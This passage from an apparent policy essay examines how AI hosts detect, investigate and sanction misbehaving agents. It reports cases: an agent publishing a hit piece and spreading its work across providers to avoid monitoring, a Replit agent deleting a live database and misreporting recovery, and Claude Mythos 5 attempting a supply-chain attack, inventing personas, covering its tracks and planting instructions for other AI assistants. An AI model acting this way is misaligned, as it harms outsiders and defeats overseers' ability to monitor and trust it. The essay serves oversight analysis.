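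It also sampled misuse, not misalignment. Bird's account would not have qualified, and would have scored low because he had no malicious intent. Safeguards designed to catch attackers may still catch some misaligned agents, since an agent that steals a password to finish a legitimate task behaves much like an attacker. They are less likely to catch an agent whose harmful action looks like ordinary customer service.

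### Why most alarms may be false

Serious misbehaviour is probably rare among the agents a large host serves, so even an accurate detector is likely to flag more innocent agents than misbehaving ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000,000 agents run on a host's models and 100 of them seriously misbehave. If a detector catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it will flag 95 misbehaving agents and about 5,000 innocent ones, so only about 1.9% of its flags will be correct.

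In general, let *p* be the share of agents that misbehave, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of well-behaved agents that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the share of flags that are right depends far more on false alarms than on missed cases. Catching all 100 misbehaving agents instead of 95 would hardly change that share, while halving *f* would almost double it. But an *f* of 0.5% is already hard to achieve. If each agent sends 500 requests and the detector checks each one separately, it can wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

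A second check can help a great deal, depending on what evidence it uses. The table compares two hypothetical checks that both confirm 80% of the correct flags, one that clears 98% of the false alarms and one that clears only half.

| Method | Flags remaining | Correct flags | Share correct | Misbehaving agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 5,095 | 95 | 1.9% | 5 |
| Second check clears 98% of false alarms | 176 | 76 | 43% | 24 |
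| Second check clears 50% of false alarms | 2,576 | 76 | 3% | 24 |

To clear 98% of false alarms, the second check probably needs new information, such as the deployer's explanation or a record from the affected service. Another classifier that processes the same text may repeat the first one's mistakes. Each version of the second check misses 19 more misbehaving agents than the first detector alone. Human reviewers might miss fewer if they checked every flag, but at ten minutes per flag that would take about 850 hours.

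Outside reports help because they let the host run the detector on a group in which misbehaviour is more common. If one in ten of the agents people complain about is misbehaving, about 95% of the same detector's flags in that group would be correct.

The total number of flags can also reveal a fault in the model, even when no single flag is reliable. If an update caused another 2,000 agents to misbehave, flags would rise from about 5,095 to nearly 7,000. The host would then have good reason to examine the update, even before it knew which agents were affected. A single flag with a 1.9% chance of being right may justify a closer look, but it is not nearly enough evidence to suspend anyone.

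### Privacy, deleted records and hidden customers

Deployers send hosts medical notes, legal drafts and private messages, so closer monitoring exposes more of this material. Privacy constraints prevented Anthropic's researchers from manually inspecting the data behind their autonomy study. European law bars authorities from requiring hosting services to carry out general monitoring, though an API host may not count as a hosting service.

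Some business customers have *zero data retention* contracts, under which the host keeps no record of their requests after answering them. The host can still run a classifier while it processes a request, but it cannot review a conversation that later turns out to matter, and it has few records for comparing requests over time. OpenAI has separate safeguard procedures for such customers when they use its cybersecurity models. Hospitals have good reasons to want these contracts, but their agents are among those that could do the most harm.

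Some deployers reach models through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter never forwards the code that a deployer uses for an end user, but it sends a hashed identity if the model provider requires one. If the deployer supplies no code, all of its users appear to the provider as a single account, and a block that one of them triggers can affect them all. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar way to pass codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A host can therefore single out one user behind an intermediary, but only if the deployer labels its users honestly.

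### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

An agent that uses several hosts is even harder to monitor. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the proposal because the project requires human involvement in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw. Willison reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh as prejudiced.

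In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes an agent's written attack on him. For days nobody knew who owned the agent. Shambaugh used public GitHub records to reconstruct its activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but the records did not show who had set it up or what instructions it had received.

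The operator then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in fixing scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six more days. The operator told Shambaugh that the agent had switched between models from several providers, so that no one company saw everything it was doing.

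None of this can be verified. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The first case would be misalignment and the second misuse. The hosts' records, if they kept any, might have shown whether a person had asked for the attack, but nobody outside knew which hosts to ask.

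Switching providers may have hidden less than the operator implied. Whichever model drafted the post must have received enough material to write an attack on a named volunteer, so its host could in principle have flagged the draft. But the next host might have received only an instruction to publish a file. If the work was divided this way, no host could have connected the rejected code, the research into Shambaugh, the post and what happened over the following six days.

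The agent's standing instructions would have given little warning. They described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right, but also not to leak private information. Shambaugh found no sign of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

### Identifiers for agents

Shambaugh had recognised crabby-rathbun as an agent before it attacked him, but he had no way to trace it to a responsible person. He has since called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The ID would consist of a unique string and attached information, for example the system's documentation, past incidents, and links to any agent that created the instance or was created by it.

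In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions without its user noticing, spamming discussion forums and sending faulty requests to several services. Each service has the agent's ID, so it can block the agent and notify the company that runs it. After several complaints about the same ID, that company investigates and may shut the agent down. Without the ID, a service could revoke the agent's access key, but the agent could move on to another service and nobody would connect the complaints.

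An ID is useful only if others can check it. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think that existing encryption and digital signatures could address these threats, but these tools cannot guarantee that the information in an ID is correct. A stolen ID could also lead others to accuse an innocent user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, describes the further risk that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and manipulate them into transferring money.

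The safety identifiers that deployers send to hosts are much more limited. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes *local* identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's system, from *global* ones, which work across the internet. Safety identifiers are local, so the next host could not have identified the matplotlib agent's operator from a code that the previous host used.

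Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and wanted services to keep admitting agents without them. Adoption was still patchy at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. BrowserUse's maker advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

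More of the necessary technology became available in 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists several examples, including version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The Linux Foundation released this version in March, and it specifies "agent cards" that agents can use to describe themselves to one another. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID helps businesses manage their agents' identities and access, and a payments specification called AP2 supports proof that a user authorised an agent's purchase. These tools mainly suit companies that want others to recognise their agents.

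Public standards are at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). It also asked for comments on how to identify and authorise agents, and how to audit their actions so that nobody can later deny them (NIST, 2026). It received over 600 formal responses, but in November it was still planning a project to demonstrate the technology (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Chinese standards documents on identity codes and identity management for agents.

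A host could not easily have issued one ID for the matplotlib agent, because the operator ran it on a separate machine and rented models from several hosts. Chan and colleagues leave the details of identifying self-run agents to future work, but suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Such an ID might have helped GitHub recognise the agent if it came back after a ban. It would not have revealed the operator unless the service also checked who was applying.

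Services that agents use could create a stronger incentive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require financial institutions to ask for an ID before an AI system makes a large transaction. Banks already have to identify their customers, so this would be a modest extension. It would be a bigger change for a site like GitHub, where an operator could contribute to other people's software without giving a name.

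## Finding out what went wrong and warning those affected

An identifier can link a damaged system to an account, but the host also needs to know why the agent acted as it did before it can choose a remedy. Retraining the model, for example, does not help much if the deployer let the agent delete anything.

### Four questions about an incident

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | Remedy if the answer is yes |
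|---|---|---|
| Did someone ask for the harm? | Standing instructions, the user's messages, signs that somebody stole the account's key | Ban whoever asked, or replace a stolen key |
| Did text that the agent read hijack it? | The web pages, emails and files that reached the model just before its behaviour changed | The deployer limits what the agent reads, and the host trains the model to resist |
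| Did the deployer give it too much access or too little oversight? | Permissions, approval steps and the log of actions, which the deployer mostly holds | The deployer narrows permissions or requires approval |
| Does the model do this in other deployments? | Replays, tests in other settings, similar flags from unrelated customers | The host retrains the model or withdraws an update |

An incident can have more than one cause. For example, a hijacked agent may do serious damage only because its deployer gave it too much access.

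An API host holds much of the evidence on whether someone told an agent to cause harm, but it can still blame the wrong person. Anthropic's September 2026 report on operations it had disrupted, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminals who stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The host would have seen those requests under the account of a victim company, which needed a warning and a new key more than a ban.

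Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to determine why an agent misbehaved. Anthropic (2026) cites the attack on the matplotlib maintainer as a real-world warning about models' own misconduct, although nobody has established whether the operator requested the attack.

Hijacking is usually done by *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The deployer and the user may both be innocent, and the attacker may have no account for the host to close.

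An investigator can test a suspected cause by replaying the incident. The host restores the conversation as it stood just before the harmful step, changes one thing and runs the model from there with simulated tools. If removing a suspicious email stops the behaviour, the email was probably the cause. If the behaviour continues whatever the investigator removes, the model itself may be the cause. One replay proves little because a model can respond differently each time. A model that misbehaves in 1% of such situations would show no misbehaviour in 50 replays about 60% of the time.

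### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which sells programming tools and builds its agent on other companies' models. The consultancy Digitalis recounts that the agent deleted the live production database during a "code and action freeze", when it was not supposed to change anything without permission. Lemkin posted at the time that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. He also wrote that the agent had wrongly told him he could not restore it.

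Nobody had asked for the deletion, and there is no sign of prompt injection in the public accounts. The agent plainly had too much access, since the freeze was only an instruction and the agent could still alter live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which should work no matter how badly the model behaves.

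Neither Replit nor a model supplier published any replays, so it is still unknown whether the model ignored such freezes in other deployments. The agent said it had "panicked", but a model can write a plausible account of its conduct that has little to do with the real cause. Digitalis attributes such failures to systems that "misinterpret or fail to follow human instructions", but those are different faults. A model that misunderstood the freeze needs better comprehension, while one that understood it and went ahead is misaligned.

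### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Much more evidence is available about an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was running a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs in total.

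In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project on GitHub and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the submission in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

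AISI was in the deployer's position here, because it set the task and supplied the tools. It had not asked for an attack on outsiders, although in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nothing in the published findings suggests that anyone had hijacked Mythos 5. The agent tried to hijack other people's AI coding assistants by leaving instructions for them to pick up. If an assistant had followed those instructions, its owner would have appeared responsible.

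The agent had too much access. AISI had deliberately allowed it onto the internet and switched off Anthropic's cyber classifiers, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. No one had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but those choices do not fully explain it, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

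*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used replays to examine the model's part. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the software replaces the earlier history with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

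After about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 in place it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers point out that a deployer would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where it might have more effect.

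Investigators therefore cannot rely on asking a model whether it would do something. Its written reasoning can also mislead them. Mythos 5 often argued, often on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too. The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified were all in favour of carrying on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could fool a monitor that reads the reasoning.

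To see whether the problem went beyond this incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 clearly needed to be fixed, regardless of any changes AISI made to its own set-up.

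Anthropic's repair of the fault is harder to judge. The later Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs in the new scenarios, but it still attacked frequently in replays of the original incident. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A host that tested its repair only on new scenarios might have concluded that the fault was fixed.

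Newer Claude models also suspect that their alignment is being tested more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore cannot tell whether later models have become safer or just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point. A fall in confirmed incidents among real customers would be more convincing than another simulation, although a host would have to wait for it.

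AISI (2026) also concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Replit's live database arguably needed safeguards that did the same.

### How a deployer's design changes what agents do

A deployer can make agents less safe without giving them any extra access. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same Claude model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data made it impossible to do both, so each program showed which goal the agent or team had favoured.

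With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and those that saw it fail patients were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as somebody else's. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to about 4 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation that responsibility had become diffuse, though they observed those three behaviours and did not assign them at random.

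The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file. A deployer could do this without changing the model. Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

The size of the gap is hard to predict, so a host that has tested its model as a single agent cannot promise that a deployer's team of agents will behave as well. When the task was to build a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. All five were Claude models and the conflicts between goals were artificial, so the results may not carry over to other companies' agents.

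### Who should investigate

A host that blames the deployer protects its model's reputation and weakens any claim that the model was defective. *Aligning AI Teams* could be convenient for Anthropic, which funded it and employs two of its four authors, but it is also unflattering because it shows that the company's training does not reliably carry over to teams. Deployers have an incentive to blame the model, but the host can usually see more of the model's reasoning and may be the only party that can rerun a version it has withdrawn.

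The AISI case partly avoided this problem. AISI and Anthropic, which have different interests, studied the same transcripts, and each published criticism of its own work, AISI of its set-up and Anthropic of its model. A few researchers on each side had access to unredacted transcripts, which AISI agreed to share with the evaluator METR for an independent review. A small company like the one in Lyon could hardly demand the same treatment after its agent deleted a customer's photographs.

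Outside investigators also tend to need the host's consent. eWeek reports that Anthropic kept a later Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing. Claimants get some leverage from the European rule that lets a court presume a defect when a host withholds evidence, but only after they have sued.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the value of preserved logs. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found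 no other cases as serious.

If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found a January incident in August. It also found the gap because an outside review was coming, before METR had reported anything. But those transcripts were records of the company's own tests, and keeping customers' conversations for as long would intrude far more on privacy. A reasonable compromise would be to preserve an account's records as soon as a credible complaint arrives. This would not work for customers with zero data retention contracts, whose own logs may be the only evidence.

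### Telling victims and other hosts

Neither American nor European law generally requires an API host to warn a stranger whom a customer's agent has harmed. European data protection law comes closest. A company that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. These notices would help people whose documents an agent had exposed, but the law does not require anyone to report a flaw in a booking system to the company that wrote it.

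AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing its findings, which it did a week after the discovery. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms, and the two organizations worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved. Anthropic says it also notified everyone affected by its four incidents.

Both had complete transcripts. An API host might see only a member's account number, so it will usually have to warn them through the deployer, who is more likely to know whom to contact. If the deployer is anonymous or is the wrongdoer, the host can warn the platform where the harm occurred, as AISI did with GitHub. A useful warning covers what the agent did and when, which weakness it used, and whether the damage is reversible.

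Other hosts need warnings because a banned customer can move to one of them and their models may share the fault. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models tested, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked even though they answered, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

Anthropic's September report covers activity by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each case and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide whom to tell and what to tell them. The report's seven subject areas, from cyber operations to the copying of models, are all forms of misuse, so none would cover a misaligned agent whose deployer was innocent.

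CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's accusation that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed their users' requests to Claude and presented its replies as coming from their own models. If this is true, those users did not know which company was running the model and would have complained to the wrong one.

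Hosts can warn one another about misalignment fairly safely, because they can share a test that reveals the fault without naming any customer. Sharing the names of suspected abusers is riskier. If Anthropic had told other hosts the name of the company whose key the criminals stole, several of them might have cut off a victim. Another host can often search its own records and reach its own conclusion using only the technical signs of an attack.

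### The police and Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over messages about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided that the messages did not meet its standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent plan to hurt people, and contacted the police only after the shooting. The case involved a person using a chatbot rather than an agent.

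Critics, including Canadian ministers, thought that if OpenAI was worried enough to ban the user, it should also have reported them to the police. OpenAI replied that reporting too many people would invade their privacy and could send police to the homes of users who posed no threat. It later loosened its standard for reporting and said it would have reported this account under the new one.

Most automated flags are likely to be false, so a host that forwarded every one would overwhelm the police. But employees had already reviewed this account and found it troubling. Requiring an *imminent* plan also seems too strict, because a host sees what people type and may never learn when they intend to act. The European duty on hosting services to report suspected threats to life does not require the threat to be imminent. It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since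 the police already knew the shooter from earlier visits to the home.

When an agent is involved, a host may have evidence of actions as well as words. If a customer's agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, the attack has already begun, so there is less doubt that the threat is real. If the agent is misaligned, there may be no suspect to report, and warning the hospital is more urgent than calling the police.

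### Reporting incidents to regulators

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report certain incidents, as does California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026 and covers the most powerful AI models.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents involving the model | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
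| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents involving the system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Model makers' duty to report these incidents already applies. The duty on providers of high-risk systems will matter once the rules for listed uses such as hiring take effect in December 2027.

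SB 53 is narrower. Its critical safety incidents include loss of control over a model, or theft of its parameters, that causes death or injury. They also include harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape control can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

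These rules would probably not require anyone to report any of the incidents described so far if they happened today in the EU or California. The gym member lost a place in a queue, and Lemkin got his data back. Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer rather than Anthropic, and its attack failed. But the attack led researchers to a fault in several widely used models. Because the rules depend mainly on how much harm occurred, a regulator may not hear about such a fault until it has seriously hurt someone.

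The three rules also don't require reports from cloud companies or model-access intermediaries that only pass requests to another company's model. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports, must also accept reports from the public, so a harmed business can report a critical safety incident itself if it can work out which model was involved.

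## Restricting or ending a developer's access

A host can act on an incident without waiting for a regulator or a court. Its terms usually allow it to do anything from refusing one request to closing the account. The choice can affect people who have done nothing wrong, because one account may serve thousands of a deployer's customers.

### From a refused request to a closed account

| Sanction | What it stops | What it breaks for innocent users |
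|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | One step of one task | The task, which may stop half done |
| Warning the deployer | Nothing, until the deployer responds | Nothing |
| Slowing the account | Harm that takes many requests | Anything that needs a quick answer, such as an agent that takes phone calls |
| Blocking one end user | Everything that user does through the deployer | The user's other agents, and anyone who shares the identifier |
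| Suspending the account | All the deployer's agents on that host, for a time | The service, for every customer of the deployer |
| Terminating the account | The same agents, permanently | The service, and any work stored only with the host |

Blocking a single request is the mildest sanction, but even that can do damage. If an agent rescheduling a patient's appointment cancels the old slot and a filter then blocks the new booking, the patient has no appointment. Filters also block legitimate work, and Anthropic accepts in its usage policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A block may also fail to stop the step, because the deployer's software can send the same request to another company's model.

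A warning leaves the agent running, so it helps only if somebody at the deployer reads it and knows what to change. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* lists automated spam and phishing among the reasons for a warning. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violations across the account. If those thresholds are counts and not percentages, a deployer with a million users will reach them sooner than one with a hundred, even if its users break the rules less often.

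Limiting how fast an account can send requests helps when harm builds up gradually. If the agent in Lyon deleted one photograph per request, a limit of ten requests a minute would make deleting all 12,000 take 20 hours, and the teacher might notice. The limit would make no difference if one command emptied the whole folder.

Blocking one end user is more precise than closing the developer's account, but it requires the deployer to have labelled its traffic with safety identifiers. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one poster complains that OpenAI shuts off developers over what their users ask, when the model could refuse the users instead. The complaint is fair if the host can tell the users apart. Otherwise, closing the developer's account may be the only way to stop a persistent abuser.

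Suspension affects everyone who relies on the account, including people who have never heard of the host and have no way to appeal. It can still be the right response even when the account's owner is innocent. OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account that it suspects someone has broken into, which would be appropriate in the case of the stolen access key. Anthropic can likewise put an organisation on hold over unusual activity while its members' own accounts stay in good standing.

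### How sure a host should be

A host that waits until it is certain will often be too late. How much suspicion is enough depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let *p* be the probability that an agent will do serious harm if the host leaves it running, *H* the harm that a suspension would prevent, and *L* the loss if the host suspends an agent that would have done no harm. Leaving the agent alone costs *pH* on average, and suspending it costs (1 − *p*)*L*. Suspension is the better bet when

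*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

Suppose a wrongful suspension would cost a deployer and its customers $20,000, and a justified one would prevent $500,000 of harm. Suspending is then worthwhile on average if the probability that it is justified exceeds 20,000 / 520,000, or about 3.8%. For a brief slowdown that costs $1,000 and prevents the same harm, the threshold is about 0.2%. These invented figures illustrate why a host can be right to act against a customer who is probably innocent.

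Flags from the hypothetical detector described earlier were right only 1.9% of the time, which falls between the two thresholds. The detector flagged 95 misbehaving agents and about 5,000 innocent ones. Slowing them all would cost innocent deployers about $5 million and prevent $47.5 million of harm, while suspending them all would cost $100 million to prevent the same amount. After the better of the two second checks, 43% of the remaining flags were right, which is easily enough to justify suspension on these numbers.

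In practice a slowdown seldom prevents as much harm as a suspension. If it prevents 60% as much, the threshold for a slowdown rises only to 0.33%, but the threshold for going further and suspending the account rises to 8.7%, because the host should now compare the extra harm that suspension would prevent ($200,000) with its extra cost ($19,000). A milder sanction that works reasonably well is therefore a good reason to suspend less often.

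The formula assumes that the host cares equally about everyone's losses, but most of *L* falls on the deployer and most of *H* on strangers. A host that considers only its own revenue will suspend small customers too readily and large ones too reluctantly.

If the model itself is misaligned, the host should also consider withdrawing the faulty update. Suspending one deployer would prevent only that deployer's share of the harm. Withdrawing the update would prevent much more, but it would disrupt every customer who relies on it. The same formula applies, with much larger values of both *L* and *H*.

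### When damage cannot be undone

If someone can repair the damage, *H* is roughly the cost of the repair plus the disruption in the meantime. Jason Lemkin got his database back after Replit's agent deleted it. If a similar recovery cost $20,000, *H* would equal *L* and the threshold for a suspension would be 50%. Without a backup, *H* would be the full value of the data, and the host should act on much weaker evidence.

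Waiting is also riskier when the harm is irreversible, such as the loss of a family's photographs. Because a host can lift a suspension, it often makes sense to suspend an agent briefly, investigate, and then decide again with better information. If the $20,000 loss builds up at $1,000 a day, a one-day suspension costs $1,000 and has a threshold of only 0.2%, assuming that the harm would otherwise have happened that day. The host would need stronger evidence to extend the suspension. A temporary suspension should therefore have an expiry date, because otherwise it can become a termination without anyone deciding that it should.

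*H* excludes harm that has already happened. After the gym agent had cancelled the stranger's reservation, suspending Andrew Bird's access would have been worthwhile only to prevent harm his agent might do next.

A suspension can do irreversible damage. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read patients' monitors and alert nurses. Cutting it off without warning might be worse than letting it continue with an occasional error, so *L* could be larger than *H*. An API host may not realise from the requests alone that patients depend on the agent. Deployers could tell hosts in advance which agents people depend on for their safety, and agree on a precaution, such as switching to an older model or calling a named person before any cut-off.

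### Developers who lost access

OpenAI was the host in the best-documented cases. The oldest is Project December, a chatbot service that the game designer Jason Rohrer built on GPT-3 in 2020, at first with a borrowed test credential. Customers could design their own chatbots, and one man made an imitation of his dead fiancée. Gadgets 360 (2021) reports that OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project or shut it down, and Futurism gives a similar account. Gadgets 360 also reports that he refused to add an automated monitoring tool. The Register reports that the dispute began after Rohrer asked OpenAI for a larger quota to serve new users brought in by a newspaper story.

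Dean.Bot imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A startup called Delphi built it for a political group that supported Phillips. In the third case, an engineer known online as STS 3D connected OpenAI's voice service to a motorised rifle that aimed and fired on spoken command. The fourth case involved Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the toy company FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o. Testers at PIRG, an American consumer group, found that it would explain where to find knives, how to light matches and, in long conversations, various sexual practices.

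The fifth case is much less certain because its only source is the affected developer. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a software developer in Kazakhstan complains about losing access in March 2026.

| Case | Who found the problem | How fast OpenAI acted | Ground given | Did access return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project December, 2021 | Apparently OpenAI, after the developer contacted it | About a year after launch | Possible misuse | No, but the service continued on other models |
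| Dean.Bot, January 2024 | The Washington Post reported on it | About a day after the report | Political campaigning, and impersonation without consent | No report that it did, and the bot went offline |
| Voice-controlled rifle, January 2025 | Videos spread online, but OpenAI says it found the violation itself | Before a reporter asked, by its own account | Weapons, and automating systems that affect personal safety | No report that it did |
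| FoloToy's bear, November 2025 | PIRG's testers | Within days of PIRG's report | Violating its policies | Apparently, within about two weeks |
| Developer in Kazakhstan, March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None, according to the developer | No, OpenAI refused the appeal within a day |

Dean.Bot and the rifle were misuse in that their makers did what they set out to do, although the group behind Dean.Bot would not have called it harm. OpenAI ended Project December because of what users might do with it, and nobody had shown that it had injured anyone. None of these cases involved an agent that broke into something or deleted data on its own initiative.

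The bear is the case closest to misalignment, because neither FoloToy nor any parent wanted it to discuss knives and sex with children. OpenAI's model wrote the replies, but OpenAI punished FoloToy. This was partly fair, because FoloToy had chosen to put a general-purpose model in a toy for small children and had not tested it well enough. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, spent about a week on a safety review and put it back on sale. Futurism then reported that customers could choose newer GPT models in the bear's settings. It is unclear how much of any improvement came from the review and how much from the change of model.

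The rifle case is the only one of the five that OpenAI says it found on its own. A spokesperson told Futurism that the company had "proactively identified" the violation. That could mean it noticed something in the API traffic, or that an employee saw the videos, which were already popular. In the other cases with a known source, the alert came from outside the company.

Hosts' own monitoring sometimes works, but journalists don't hear about it when a host quietly bans an account that its classifier flagged, so most of the famous cases are ones that outsiders found. Anthropic's safeguards and investigators identified the 832 malicious accounts in its study of cyber misuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes OpenAI's report on accounts it had banned, including some linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.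 Both examples involve misuse, and there is still no well-documented case in which a host's own monitoring caught another company's misaligned agent and the host then cut it off.

### Cut-offs for commercial reasons

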